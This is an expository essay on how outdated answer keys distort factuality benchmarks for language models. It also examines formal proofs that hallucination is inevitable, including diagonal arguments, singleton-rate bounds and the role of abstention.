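Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, looked for outdated answers in five well-known benchmarks. They used a language model to pick out the time-sensitive questions, those whose factual answers can change. On July 18 and 19, 2025, they ran an automated web search for the current answer to each. Eight models answered the same questions, and a model grader compared their replies with both the benchmark's answer key and the search result.

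For each question, let *k* be the answer in the key, *c* the current answer and *m* the model's answer. If *n* is the number of time-sensitive questions and N counts those that meet a condition, the three measures are:

- The dataset drift score is the share of questions whose stored answer differs from the current one: N(*k* ≠ *c*) / *n*.
- The evaluation misleading rate is the share on which the model gives the current answer and the key marks it wrong: N(*m* = *c* and *m* ≠ *k*) / *n*.
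- The temporal alignment gap is the share of replies that match the current answer minus the share that match the key: (N(*m* = *c*) − N(*m* = *k*)) / *n*.

TruthfulQA has 160 time-sensitive questions. The published percentages for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, correspond to these counts:

| GPT-4o-mini's replies | Match the key | Don't match the key |
|---|---|---|
| Match the current answer | 45 | 37 |
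| Don't match the current answer | 12 | 66 |

The misleading rate is 37/160, or 23%. The alignment gap is smaller, at (82 − 57)/160 or about 16 percentage points, because the 12 replies that earned credit for an outdated or otherwise wrong answer partly offset the 37 that lost credit for a current one. The gap could therefore be zero even when many verdicts are wrong.

Across the five benchmarks, between 24% and 64% of the time-sensitive answers were outdated, and up to 24% of a model's replies to such questions were correct but penalized. These figures sound alarming, but most questions in these benchmarks are not time-sensitive. Multiplying by the time-sensitive share gives the effect on the whole benchmark:

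| Benchmark | Time-sensitive questions | Outdated, of time-sensitive | Outdated, of all | GPT-4o-mini correct but penalized, of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (2017) | 2% | 37% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| BoolQ (2019) | 14% | 64% | 8.8% | 2.4% |
| Natural Questions (2019) | 10% | 24% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA (2022) | 20% | 37% | 7.2% | 4.5% |
| SelfAware (2023) | 11% | 28% | 3.2% | 2.5% |

As with keys that were wrong from the start, an effect of 2% to 5% matters most for very accurate models. Age alone doesn't explain the differences in drift scores, since BoolQ and Natural Questions both came out in 2019 but have scores of 64% and 24%.

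### Problems with the study

The "current" answers came from a search that was sometimes wrong. Human reviewers judged about 90% of a sample of 105 search results to be accurate. If the other 10% were random errors that matched nothing in the key, the true drift in Natural Questions would be about 15% instead of 24%. Errors could also hide drift. The search instructions allowed evidence that was "not the most recent," so an old web page could confirm an outdated answer in the key.

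Some of the published figures also contradict each other. BoolQ has 450 time-sensitive yes/no questions, and the drift score implies that 287 of the stored answers were outdated. GPT-4o-mini's replies matched the current answer 350 times and the stored answer 330 times, a total of 680. But a reply can match both only on the 163 questions whose stored answers were still current, so the total should be at most 287 + 2 × 163 = 613. The Natural Questions results are also odd, because they imply that GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer to 192 of the 193 questions with outdated stored answers, but to only about 103 of the other 605.

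The grader is a likely cause, since it compared free-text answers two at a time. It could mark a vague reply as matching both the key and the search result, while marking those two as not matching each other. This casts doubt on the 64% and on the highest misleading rate, 24% for GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions.

Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B had the highest misleading rates overall, and suggest from this that old answer keys are a bigger problem for newer models. But both models helped produce the "current" answers. GPT-4o-mini extracted answers from Wikipedia results, and Qwen2.5-14B decided when a search had found enough. This may be part of why their replies agreed with the search results.

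All eight models were small and dated from 2023 or 2024. Stronger models with later cutoffs should give more current answers, so more of their correct answers would probably be marked wrong under the same keys, especially if they can search. The drift score is the upper limit on this penalty, because a model can only lose points this way where the key is outdated.

### Old passages

An outdated benchmark can also affect what a model answers. Each BoolQ question comes with a Wikipedia passage, and Jiang and colleagues asked the questions with and without it. Adding the passage moved seven of the eight models toward the key and away from the current answer. The alignment gap fell from +2.7 points to −12.2 for Qwen2.5-7B and from +4.9 to −15.8 for Ministral-8B.

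Jiang and colleagues conclude that outdated passages make models revert to obsolete answers. The direction of the effect is believable, but its size depends on the doubtful search results for BoolQ. When the search result was wrong and the passage was right, models improved by moving toward the passage. BoolQ also tests reading comprehension, so models are supposed to answer from the passage. A model that does so is faithful to its source, as Copilot was when it relied on a 2023 article about NATO. The result is misleading when an evaluator reports it as a measure of whether the model's answers are true today.

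### Putting a date in the question

The simplest remedy is to ask about a fixed time. The answer to "Who was Apple's chief executive in July 2026?" will always be Tim Cook. The date has to be precise enough, because "in 2026" would allow both Cook and John Ternus.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) tests models on 1,913 Japanese claims taken from chatbot answers. It ties each claim's label to the date when the evidence was collected, so later changes in the world can't make the label wrong. However, the benchmark can't provide the right label for any other date.

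Dated questions measure something slightly different from what most users need. A model could answer the July 2026 question correctly and still name Cook when asked who runs Apple now. It could also recall both names but not the date of the handover, like the models that recalled medical recommendations but not which year they belonged to.

### Storing the period with the answer

A more flexible key records when each answer holds. In the benchmark Kim and colleagues built from temporal databases, every row has fields for a start and an end date. For Apple's CEO, one row would list Cook from August 2011 to September 1, 2026, and the next would list Ternus from that day with no end date. A program can look up the answer for any date, and for a question about the present it selects the row without an end date.

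This works only if each question has one answer at a time. The database owner therefore declares rules such as "a country and a role determine one name at any moment," and the program uses these rules to choose what to ask about. It can also produce more complicated questions, such as which Brazilian president left office exactly four months before May 1, 2019 (Michel Temer, according to the answer key). GPT-4o translated the database queries into ordinary English correctly 91.5% of the time, so some questions may not match their stored answers.

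A key with dated answers can separate stale answers from fabricated ones, as Elbadry and colleagues did with Wikidata's dated lists of officeholders. An evaluator can also grade an old reply against the facts on the day the model wrote it. But somebody still has to update the database. If nobody enters the end of Cook's term, the key's answer about the present will become outdated unnoticed, though its answers about past years will remain correct.

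### Refreshing the benchmark

Other benchmarks are meant to stay current, either by replacing the questions or by updating the answers. *RealTime QA* (2022) published new questions about current events every week. *FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) introduced FreshQA, which keeps the same 600 questions but updates the answers when they change.

RealTime QA and *FreshQA* both show how hard it is to keep updating a benchmark by hand. Kim and colleagues report that updates to RealTime QA stopped because of the cost of writing the questions. *FreshQA* is meant to be updated weekly or on request, according to its FreshLLMs page. A copy of that page at Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, lists dated versions up to May 2025, but none between December 18, 2024, and February 3, 2025. Donald Trump took office on January 20, so for two weeks the latest version would have had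 the wrong answer to any question about the current US president.

A model may not need recent information to match an up-to-date answer key. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026) report in *LiveNewsBench* that Gemini 3 Pro, without internet access, got 74% of FreshQA right, and 47% of the questions with fast-changing answers. They argue that many of the answers change slowly and predictably, so a model can often recall or work them out.

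For their own benchmark, a language model writes new questions from recent news articles, and a person checks some of them. The person rejected about 15% of the questions that had passed every automated check. Without search, Gemini 3 Pro got only 20.5% of the checked questions right. Some of its correct answers may have been good guesses, since several models correctly inferred that the CIA had carried out a strike on a Venezuelan dock.

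The first release cost about $700, and the researchers have committed to quarterly updates. But they leave out questions whose answers might change, so the benchmark tests whether a model can find recent news but not whether it gives outdated answers about older facts. *DynaQuest* comes closer to testing this, because its questions are about facts that differ between two versions of a Wikipedia page.

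Two benchmarks from 2026 use computer programs to update the answers. *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces RT-QA, which pairs each of 320 Chinese questions with a script that reads the answer from a website at the moment of the test. For one question, the answer is Beijing's average temperature over the past three days. Scripts break when websites change their layout, and about 5% needed repair during the evaluation.

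The other is *LiveSearch*, which Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built for financial questions. A program computes the answers from a professional data service every day and saves them under that date. Over three days in September 2026, 76 of 109 answers (70%) changed at least once. Someone who copied the previous day's key would have got more than 60% of the questions wrong. With web search, GPT-6 Astra scored 74.5% and Claude Opus 5 scored 76.2%.

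Even a key updated daily depends on what "latest" means. For a rarely traded Hong Kong stock, LiveSearch defines the latest session as the last one with any trades, but public web pages may show a more recent day without trades. A model that reports the more recent day is marked wrong, although its answer is arguably up to date. The data service is also proprietary, so outsiders can't run the programs to check the answers.

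### Scores that no longer compare

Refreshing a benchmark makes its scores harder to compare over time. Suppose a model without search scores 70% in March and 60% in September. The model hasn't changed, so either its knowledge is more out of date or the new questions are harder. A second model that scores 65% in September would look worse than the first model did in March, even though it did better on the same test.

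The problem grows as more of the questions change. LiveBench, a general test of mathematics, coding and other skills, replaces about a sixth of its questions every month, according to *Position* (2026), a paper about claims of record scores. Two scores recorded roughly six months apart may come from entirely different questions.

Keeping the same questions and updating only the answers solves only part of the problem. Wang and colleagues compared results on the same 85 questions from September 14 and 16. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 57 right on both days, but 11 of its answers went from right to wrong and 11 from wrong to right. It lost six points on questions whose correct answers were the same on both dates, so the changing answer key can't explain all of the differences.

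Testing every model on the same day removes differences in the answer key, but one day of testing may be too little to compare them reliably. On RT-QA, Claude 4.5 led DeepSeek-V3.2 by 13 percentage points on January 10, 2026, and by 2 the next day. Its average lead over six days was 8 points. Zhou and colleagues attribute such swings to models relying on short search previews instead of opening the pages.

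An evaluator could keep scores comparable by continuing to use one old version of the answer key, but models would again lose points for giving current answers. Rerunning every model on each new version avoids this but costs more, and a model can't be rerun once its developer withdraws it.

A cheaper option is to save the replies and grade them again. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, did this in October 2026 after correcting its answer on acute rheumatic fever to match the current guideline, and none of the 28 models had to be run again. Its release notes also list which versions have comparable scores. Rescoring works well when the old key was already wrong on the day of the test. If the guideline changed afterward, the updated key would penalize a reply that was correct when the model gave it, so the evaluator also has to save the date of each reply.

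## Do proofs about computation show that every model must hallucinate?

A benchmark can check only a finite number of questions, so even a perfect score against a perfect answer key wouldn't prove that a model never hallucinates. A mathematical proof could cover every possible question. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) gave the best-known proof of this kind in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, and concluded that no design or training data can eliminate hallucination from language models. The survey *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) presents this conclusion as a reason to aim for fewer hallucinations instead of none. The 2024 proof is correct, but its result is narrower than the paper's title suggests.

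### Truth as a function

Xu and colleagues avoid having to define truth in the real world by replacing it with a function, *f*. For any finite string of text *s*, *f*(*s*) is the only correct output. The function has to be computable, meaning that some program could work out *f*(*s*) for every *s* in a finite number of steps. A model is also a computable function from strings to strings. It trains on pairs (*s*, *f*(*s*)), one after another, and *h*ᵢ is the model after *i* pairs.

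The model hallucinates with respect to *f* if, at every stage *i*, there is at least one string *s* for which

*h*ᵢ(*s*) ≠ *f*(*s*).

The training conditions are favorable, because training can continue for any finite time on any finite number of examples, all of them correct. But the standard is strict, because a single mismatch among infinitely many strings counts as hallucination, and a correct answer in different words is a mismatch too. Hallucination here means any failure to reproduce *f* exactly, whereas it ordinarily means a false statement that a model presents as true.

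### Three models, three questions

The proof uses the diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor invented in the 19th century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. The models' answers can be arranged in a table with a column for every possible string and a row for every model at every stage of training. The rows start with model 0 before training, then model 1 before training, then model 0 after one example, and continue so that every combination appears. The truth function is then defined to differ from the first row on the first string, from the second row on the second string, and so on down the diagonal, so every row is wrong about at least one string.

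Here is a miniature version with three models and the diagonal in bold:

| | Is 7 prime? | Is 9 prime? | Is 11 prime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **Yes** | Yes | Yes |
| Model B | Yes | **No** | Yes |
| Model C | No | No | **Yes** |
| Constructed truth | No | Yes | No |

Model A is wrong about the first question, B about the second and C about the third, because the bottom row has the opposite answer in each case. A fourth model might answer "No, Yes, No" and match the bottom row so far. The construction then adds a fourth question and sets its correct answer to the opposite of that model's answer.

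In the full table, the constructed truth is

*f*(*s*ₖ) = Δ(the answer of row *k* to *s*ₖ),

where Δ is any simple rule that turns a string into a different one. The models train on examples of *f*, which looks circular. But the model in row *k* has seen at most the first *k* strings, and the construction has fixed their answers before it reaches that row.

Xu and colleagues prove three versions of the result. The first covers any list of models that a program can generate. This includes every model whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of its input, a group they think includes all existing models. The second shows that each model in such a list can be made wrong on infinitely many strings, by choosing a correct answer for string *k* that differs from the answers in every row up to and including row *k*. The third applies to any single computable model, which it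 treats as a list of one.

### A truth built to defeat the models

Model B's answers to all three questions in the table are correct in ordinary arithmetic but wrong in the constructed world, where 9 is prime and 7 isn't. The construction doesn't depend on what a question means.

A fairer reading treats the strings as inputs to an unknown rule that the model has to infer from examples. The theorem then shows that no single way of training a model can learn every computable rule. This limit is real, but Xu and colleagues also prove in an appendix that for any list of rules a program can generate, some model can learn every rule on it. They extend the limit to the real world by claiming that the formal world is part of it. That would be enough only if the questions people ask include the ones that the construction produced.

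Another of their theorems uses the same trick on a more familiar task. Suppose a model has seen every comparison among the first 100 songs in a ranking, and a user asks whether song 101 ranks above song 102. The proof defines the ranking to be the opposite of whatever the model answers. The first 100 songs give no information about the order of the next two, so a good model would decline to answer.

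The paper's experiments don't confirm the theorem either. Xu and colleagues asked several models, the newest from 2024, to list every string of a given length made from the letters *a* and *b*. All of them failed by length seven, where the full list has 128 strings. A few lines of code can produce that list, so limits on what computers can do don't explain the failure.

Some hard questions, however, are natural ones. The question "Will this program ever stop running?" has a fixed meaning, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can answer it correctly in every case. A model that had to reply yes or no would be wrong about some programs in the actual world, not just in a hypothetical world with different facts. The argument for inevitability is therefore strongest when the model has to give a definite answer.

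### Does "I don't know" count as an error?

Under the formal definition, "I don't know" is a hallucination whenever *f*(*s*) is something else. Xu and colleagues don't apply this definition consistently. In their discussion, they accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and in an experiment on orderings, they would have passed a model that replied "unknown" to every question about unfamiliar strings. They limit their practical claim to "useful" models, which eventually answer a question from outside their training data, however many they decline first. Once a model answers such a question, the construction can define a ground truth that contradicts its answer.

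OpenAI's 2025 paper on hallucination, which uses the term in its ordinary sense of a plausible falsehood, gives a counterexample that combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator. The system answers a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and well-formed sums such as 3 + 8. It replies "I don't know" to everything else.

This system is a computable function from strings to strings, so it qualifies as a language model in the formal sense. It is also "useful", because it can work out sums that nobody stored. The diagonal construction can make it wrong only by describing a world in which 3 + 8 isn't 11. In the actual world it makes no mistakes. Xu and colleagues have shown that every useful model would be wrong under some possible truth, but people who ask whether hallucination is inevitable usually want to know whether every model must make mistakes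 about the actual world.

The counterexample doesn't show that a model as broad as ChatGPT could do the same. Its stored answers can also go out of date, as an answer key can. OpenAI's researchers use the example to argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining and make errors for statistical reasons.

Xu and colleagues also concede that their theorem doesn't apply when a model gets information about *f* from somewhere other than training examples, such as a search engine. But a model with a frozen copy of Wikipedia is still a program, so a diagonal construction could produce an *f* that it gets wrong. The exemption makes sense only if the outside source has access to the truth itself. For most questions about the actual world, a good reference source comes much closer to having such access than anything in the formal setting does.

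### Infinitely many errors that almost never happen

Even where errors are unavoidable, the theorem doesn't show how often a user would meet one. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, address this directly. They first strengthen the negative result. They let each input have a whole set of acceptable outputs, so paraphrases no longer count as errors, and prove that a single truth exists on which every computable model fails infinitely often. (That truth can't itself be computable, since a program that computed acceptable answers would be a model without errors.)

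They then measure the probability of an error instead of the number of errors. If *S* is a question drawn at random from those that users ask, and *F*(*S*) is its set of acceptable answers, the hallucination probability of a model *h* is

Pr[*h*(*S*) is not in *F*(*S*)].

Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough correct training data can bring the probability of hallucination arbitrarily close to zero, even for a ground truth that every model gets wrong on infinitely many inputs.

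The two results are compatible because an infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability. Suppose the questions are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a user asks question *k* with probability 1/2ᵏ. A model that answers the first 20 correctly and the rest incorrectly makes infinitely many errors. But the chance that a user asks a question after the first 20 is 1/2²⁰, about one in a million.

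*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) finds a similar gap in another formal setting, where an algorithm is given examples from an unknown language and must produce new strings from it. For some collections of languages, an algorithm can achieve an error rate of zero in the long run, but no algorithm is guaranteed to eventually stop making errors. For example, an algorithm that made errors only at its 10th, 100th and 1,000th outputs, and so on, would never stop making them, but its error rate would approach zero.

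The proof by Suzuki and colleagues relies on a program that stores every question and answer in its training data and returns an empty string for anything else. There are only finitely many strings up to any given length, and very long questions are rare, so with enough data the program will have seen nearly everything users are likely to ask.

For questions of up to 20 characters, written with 26 letters and a space, the formula from Suzuki and colleagues puts "enough" at more than 10³⁰ examples. Large models are trained on trillions of tokens, and a trillion is 10¹². Suzuki and colleagues don't offer the formula as a practical estimate, and they prove that no method can do much better without assumptions about how language works. Real models need far less data because language and facts have regularities, which the proof deliberately ignores.

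The guarantee also requires that the training answers are correct, that users' questions come from the same distribution as the training questions, and that the truth stays fixed. The paper sets aside changes in acceptable answers "depending on the era". A question about Apple's chief executive breaks the last condition because the answer can change. The result is therefore a good reply to the diagonal argument, but a poor guide to how often models will hallucinate in practice. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that if hallucination is common in practice, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not a limit on computation.

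Their sense of hallucination is still wider than the ordinary one. If the memorizing program returns an empty string for a new question, that can count as a hallucination under the formal definition, but most people would call it declining to answer. In the ordinary sense, this program never hallucinates if its stored answers are true, much like OpenAI's database.

### How much must a model leave unanswered?

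A model that always abstains is never wrong, but it is useless, so the practical question is how much a model can answer without ever being wrong. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, studies this for yes-or-no questions. He defines a hallucination as an incorrect definite answer and doesn't count abstention as an error. This definition covers only some of what is ordinarily called hallucination.

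His main example comes from logic. A consistent formal theory strong enough for ordinary arithmetic proves some sentences, refutes others and leaves the rest unsettled. One program can list all the provable sentences, and another can list all the refutable ones. But the two sets are computably inseparable, meaning that no program that always finishes can put every provable sentence on one side and every refutable sentence on the other.

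Suppose a model always replied, and said "yes" to every provable sentence and "no" to every refutable one. Its "yes" answers would separate the two sets, which is impossible. A model that makes no errors must therefore abstain on some sentences that have a proof or a refutation. It must abstain on infinitely many of them, because a programmer could fill a finite number of gaps with a stored list of answers.

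The difficulty is that a chatbot has to stop searching at some point and reply. A program could search for a proof and a refutation side by side and answer as soon as it found either one. It would eventually be right about every sentence that the theory settles. On an unsettled sentence, however, it would search forever, and nobody could be sure whether to keep waiting. Some of the searches a chatbot cuts short would therefore have succeeded.

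Other parts of mathematics don't have this problem. An algorithm can settle every sentence of Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication. However, the time it takes can grow as fast as 2 to the power 2ᶜⁿ, where *n* is the length of the sentence and *c* is a constant. Xu and colleagues list Presburger arithmetic among the problems prone to hallucination for this reason, but a model that runs out of time can still abstain.

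Imamura presents his result as a consequence of established theorems and says it doesn't estimate how often deployed models hallucinate. It also doesn't give the share of questions that a model must decline. The limit doesn't apply to the questions in most hallucination tests, because a table could list the correct answers to any finite set of questions about people, dates or medicines, though getting those answers and keeping them current is hard.

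### Questions unlike anything in training

Suzuki and colleagues assume that users ask the kinds of questions on which the model trained. Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, rejects that assumption for any system meant to handle unlimited tasks in a future that may not resemble the past. He separates three sources of error:

- The world has changed since the model learned about it. He calls this outdated knowledge and doesn't count it as hallucination.
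- The model gives an answer that conflicts with a fact in its own training data. Developers can in principle correct this, because the training data is finite.
- The model extends what it learned to a new case and gets it wrong. He considers this unavoidable.

His sense is therefore close to the ordinary one, except that a stale answer about Apple's chief executive wouldn't count.

The argument for the third kind of error is an old one about induction. Bowen Xu's example is a turkey that is fed at the same time every day and concludes that it always will be, but one day it is slaughtered instead. Many different rules fit any finite set of examples, and they give different answers for new cases. Machine learning has a formal counterpart in the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which nobody can show that one way of generalizing is better than another without some assumption about which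 cases will come up. Bowen Xu adds that a second model trained to catch the errors doesn't solve the problem, because it has to generalize too.

The premises support a weaker conclusion than the one in the title. They show that past experience can't guarantee a correct answer to a new question, but not that errors will happen, and certainly not that they will be common. The turkey is also an awkward example, since its mistake looks a lot like a failure to anticipate change, the kind of error that the paper excludes.

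Bowen Xu criticizes the earlier proof because real inputs and outputs have a limited length, so there are only finitely many of them, and because many questions have more than one right answer. He illustrates the adversarial world with a short exchange in which a tester rejects every answer to 1 + 1, including "I don't know", and changes the correct answer each time.

But he rejects abstention as a way to avoid his conclusion. He writes that a system shouldn't reply "I don't know" to 1 × 2 if it knows that 1 + 1 = 2 and that doubling a number means adding it to itself. That is true, but those two facts determine the answer, so no guessing is needed. A model could answer such questions and still decline those for which several answers fit its information. It would lose some correct guesses, and it would need a reliable way to tell the two kinds of question apart. The paper shows that no such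 method can be perfect in an unlimited world, but leaves open how good one could be in practice.

### When a model's components compete

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, argues from economics instead of computability. He pictures a model's internal components as bidders in an auction, each with some knowledge and each trying to influence the answer. An ideal process would have four properties:

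- Each component does best by reporting its knowledge truthfully, whatever the others report.
- The credits and charges for the components' contributions add up to zero. This stands for the requirement that the answer contain no more confidence than the components supplied.
- A component with relevant knowledge loses nothing by taking part.
- The final answer is the best one that the available knowledge allows.

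Karpowicz proves that these four properties can't all hold when the components "contest" a fact, meaning that they all contain it and each can get credit for it. Economists have shown that truthful reporting and the best outcome together require payments of a particular form. Those payments can balance if each component contains different knowledge. If they all contain the same fact, part of the credit depends on every report at once, and no set of payments can cancel it. Karpowicz acknowledges that the proof never uses the third property, so the other three conflict even without it.

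The conflict disappears if some available answer can express the whole relevant truth. It can also disappear under a weaker standard of honesty, where truthful reporting only has to be a component's best choice on average. Karpowicz doesn't claim that every model or every query must fail, and he leaves tests on real models to later work.

A second version of the argument uses probabilities. Suppose two components assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the word that comes next, and the model averages them to 0.5. A standard penalty for a forecast is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The average of the two components' penalties is (0.105 + 2.303)/2 = 1.204, but the penalty for the combined forecast is 0.693, a difference of 0.511. If both components had assigned 0.5, the difference would have been zero.

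Karpowicz interprets this difference as confidence that the components didn't supply. But averaging two forecasts is often sensible, and the calculation is the same whether the word completes a true sentence or a false one. In a third version, about the transformer (the network design behind most language models), the size of the difference depends on how the analyst divides the model into components, even though the model's output stays the same.

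Karpowicz uses "hallucination" to mean excess confidence, which is far from the ordinary sense because it can accompany a correct answer. His example is a question about the outcome of talks between two countries, where the model has information about the subject of the talks but not how they ended. One possible reply is that the countries were negotiating a trade agreement and that the model has no information about the result. He describes this reply as truthful but possibly unsatisfying, so it falls short of his ideal. It contains no false statement, and a test that accepts honest uncertainty would not count it as a hallucination.

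## Does learning from limited data force a model to invent facts?

A model may get a birthday wrong simply because it never read the date. Limits on computation don't explain the error, since a birthday is easy to store and takes no computation. Kalai and Vempala (2023) built on this idea of missing facts in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proving that a model that imitates real text well will write false statements at about the rate at which real text contains facts missing from its training data.

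### Facts that appear only once

The theorem is about arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. By contrast, anyone who knows how numbers work can tell that 17 is less than 252,395 without having seen it written down. A model can know an arbitrary fact only if its training data contains it. False statements of this kind also far outnumber true ones.

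Kalai and Vempala give the model ideal conditions. They assume that every training document is true, contains at most one arbitrary fact and is sampled independently from a world that never changes. The model writes documents without a prompt. They also assume that nothing in the data makes one unseen statement more likely to be true than another.

The first step is to estimate how much the data leaves out. Suppose the data consists of ten statements about lunches, of which one appears four times, another three times and three others once each. The chance that the next statement from the same source will be new is roughly three in ten, by an estimate that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. If we set aside one of the ten statements at random, it will be new compared with the other nine only if it appeared once, which is true of three of the ten. The next statement should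 be about as likely to be new as the one set aside. The estimate is crude with only ten statements but becomes accurate for large samples.

The share of future statements that the data lacks is called the missing mass, and the share of training statements that appear exactly once is the singleton rate. (Kalai and Vempala call singletons "monofacts.")

The second step uses a special sense of calibration, in which the statements a model writes with a given probability appear in real text, on average, with that same probability. A model that only repeated the lunches in its training data would not be calibrated, because those lunches would make up all of its output but only about 70% of real text. A calibrated model therefore has to write new statements about 30% of the time. The training data doesn't show which new statements are true, and nearly all of them are false, so about 30% of what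 the model writes is false.

The full result holds with a probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*.

Here *n* is the number of training documents, and the hallucination rate is a share of everything the model writes. The last two terms are tiny when the data is large and falsehoods vastly outnumber facts. Kalai and Vempala also show that a nearly calibrated model need not hallucinate at more than the singleton rate, so nobody could prove a much higher minimum.

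### Writing is at least as hard as checking

In the *Nature* paper that also proposes open rubrics, Kalai and colleagues extended the theory to chatbots, which people usually ask questions and which can decline to answer. They start by comparing the task of writing valid text with a yes-or-no test of whether a text is valid. Half the test items are valid texts, drawn the same way as the training data, and half are errors picked at random.

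Any language model can take this test. If *E* is the number of possible errors, it accepts a text when it gives that text a probability above 1/*E*, and otherwise rejects it. The first theorem is

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − *V*/*E* − δ,

where *V* is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at this one threshold. It is the difference between the share of the model's own output that lies above the threshold and the share of real text that does.

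The factor of 2 comes from the two ways to fail the test. An error that the model accepts makes up only 1/(2*E*) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/*E*. It therefore contributes at least twice as much to the writing errors as to the test errors.

The model can also reject valid text. Suppose the valid texts it rejects make up 20% of real text, and so 10% of the test. If δ is zero, 20% of the model's output also lies below the threshold. Valid texts below the threshold can make up at most *V*/*E* of the output, because there are at most *V* of them and each has a probability of at most 1/*E*. The rest of the 20% must be errors. When *V*/*E* is small, these errors make up nearly 20% of the output, again about twice the error rate on the test.

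So whatever makes valid text hard to recognize also makes it hard to write. One cause of this difficulty is a model badly suited to the task. Some language models of the 1980s predicted each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of," such a model can't reliably choose between "her mind" and "his mind," because "She" is too far back. If half the sentences start with "She" and half with "He," it will be wrong at least half the time.

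A better model can avoid errors of that kind. OpenAI reports that DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK." DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. But a better model still can't work out an arbitrary birthday it has never seen, because nothing in its data distinguishes the right date from the wrong ones.

### A minimum error rate for birthdays

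The second theorem deals with these arbitrary facts. Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a list of possible answers. The training data contains *N* examples, each a question with either its correct answer or "I don't know," which also counts as valid. The singleton rate, *s*, is now the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once, divided by *N*. If every question has at least *E* wrong answers, then with a probability of at least 99%

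error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

A birthday has 364 wrong dates. With a singleton rate of 20%, 100 million training examples and perfect calibration, the minimum is

0.20 − 2/364 − (35 + 6 × 18.4)/10,000 ≈ 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.18.

The model would therefore get at least about 18% of birthday questions wrong. With one million examples, the guaranteed minimum drops to about 8%, because the singleton rate is then a less certain estimate of how much is missing.

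In the proof, Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model whose error rate is close to this minimum. It memorizes every answer in its training data. For any other question, it outputs "I don't know" at the same rate as the training text and otherwise picks a date at random. With the same numbers, its error rate is at most about 20.1%.

The 20% is a share of training examples, not of people. Suppose the data gives the birthdays of 1,000 obscure people once each and those of 10 celebrities 400 times each. Singletons are then 99% of the people but only 1,000 of the 5,000 examples, or 20%. The error rate also gives more weight to questions that come up often in the training text, so people who ask a chatbot mostly about obscure relatives would see more errors than one would expect from the theorem.

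Both theorems assume error-free training data, and false statements in real data should only increase hallucination. The theorems apply to any calibrated model, whatever its internal design. In practice, this means a model straight after pretraining, because pretraining produces this kind of calibration.

Facts that appear only once in the training data don't explain every hallucination. Countries' capitals appear many times, so their singleton rate is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong. But the titles of books and articles also appear many times, on publishers' pages, CVs and reading lists, and models are known for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the network itself, which stores titles less reliably than a database would. The theory also doesn't cover outdated answers, because it assumes that facts don't change.

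### How later training can escape

Pretraining keeps δ small because a model with a large δ could still easily improve. For example, if the texts above the threshold make up 80% of real text but only 70% of the model's output, raising all their probabilities by the same factor would lower the loss, the measure of prediction error that pretraining minimizes. The slope of the loss under this kind of rescaling equals δ, so a model at a minimum of the loss should have a δ of about zero.

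Adding more "I don't know" replies to the training text doesn't solve the problem, and the theorem already allows for them. A calibrated model learns how often writers decline to answer a particular question, which depends on what those writers knew. Obituary writers usually know the date of birth, so the model learns to give one with the same certainty, even when the date wasn't in its training text.

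Training after pretraining can instead reward the model for abstaining when it doesn't know the answer. A model that repeats every birthday it has read and declines to give any others makes no errors, but abstentions are much more common in its answers than in the training text. In the birthday example, its δ is about 0.20, close to the singleton rate, so the theorem no longer guarantees any errors.

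A model that abstains to avoid inventing facts loses calibration only in the special sense that its output no longer matches the frequencies of real text. It can still be perfectly calibrated in the usual sense, where a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues write that models trained not to hallucinate should be "poorly calibrated," which could easily be misread as saying that such models have to be overconfident.

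The evidence they offer for this trade-off is also weaker than it looks. Kalai and Vempala, like OpenAI, reprint a chart comparing GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions with its accuracy. The two matched closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterward. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that their theorem concerns a different kind of calibration. If anything, losing the kind shown in the chart makes it harder for a model to abstain when it should.

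Kalai and Vempala warn readers not to conclude that hallucination is inevitable, despite the "must" in their title. Their result applies to pretraining alone, and they present later training as a way to reduce hallucination.

### Does the singleton rate predict real errors?

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns tested the prediction by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. Their simplest models predicted each word from the one before it. They trained these models on 10,000 statements about films, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%.

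This fits the theorem, because miscalibration also rose and the formula subtracts it. But the singleton rate alone would have been a poor estimate of the hallucination rate, since it was up to twice as high.

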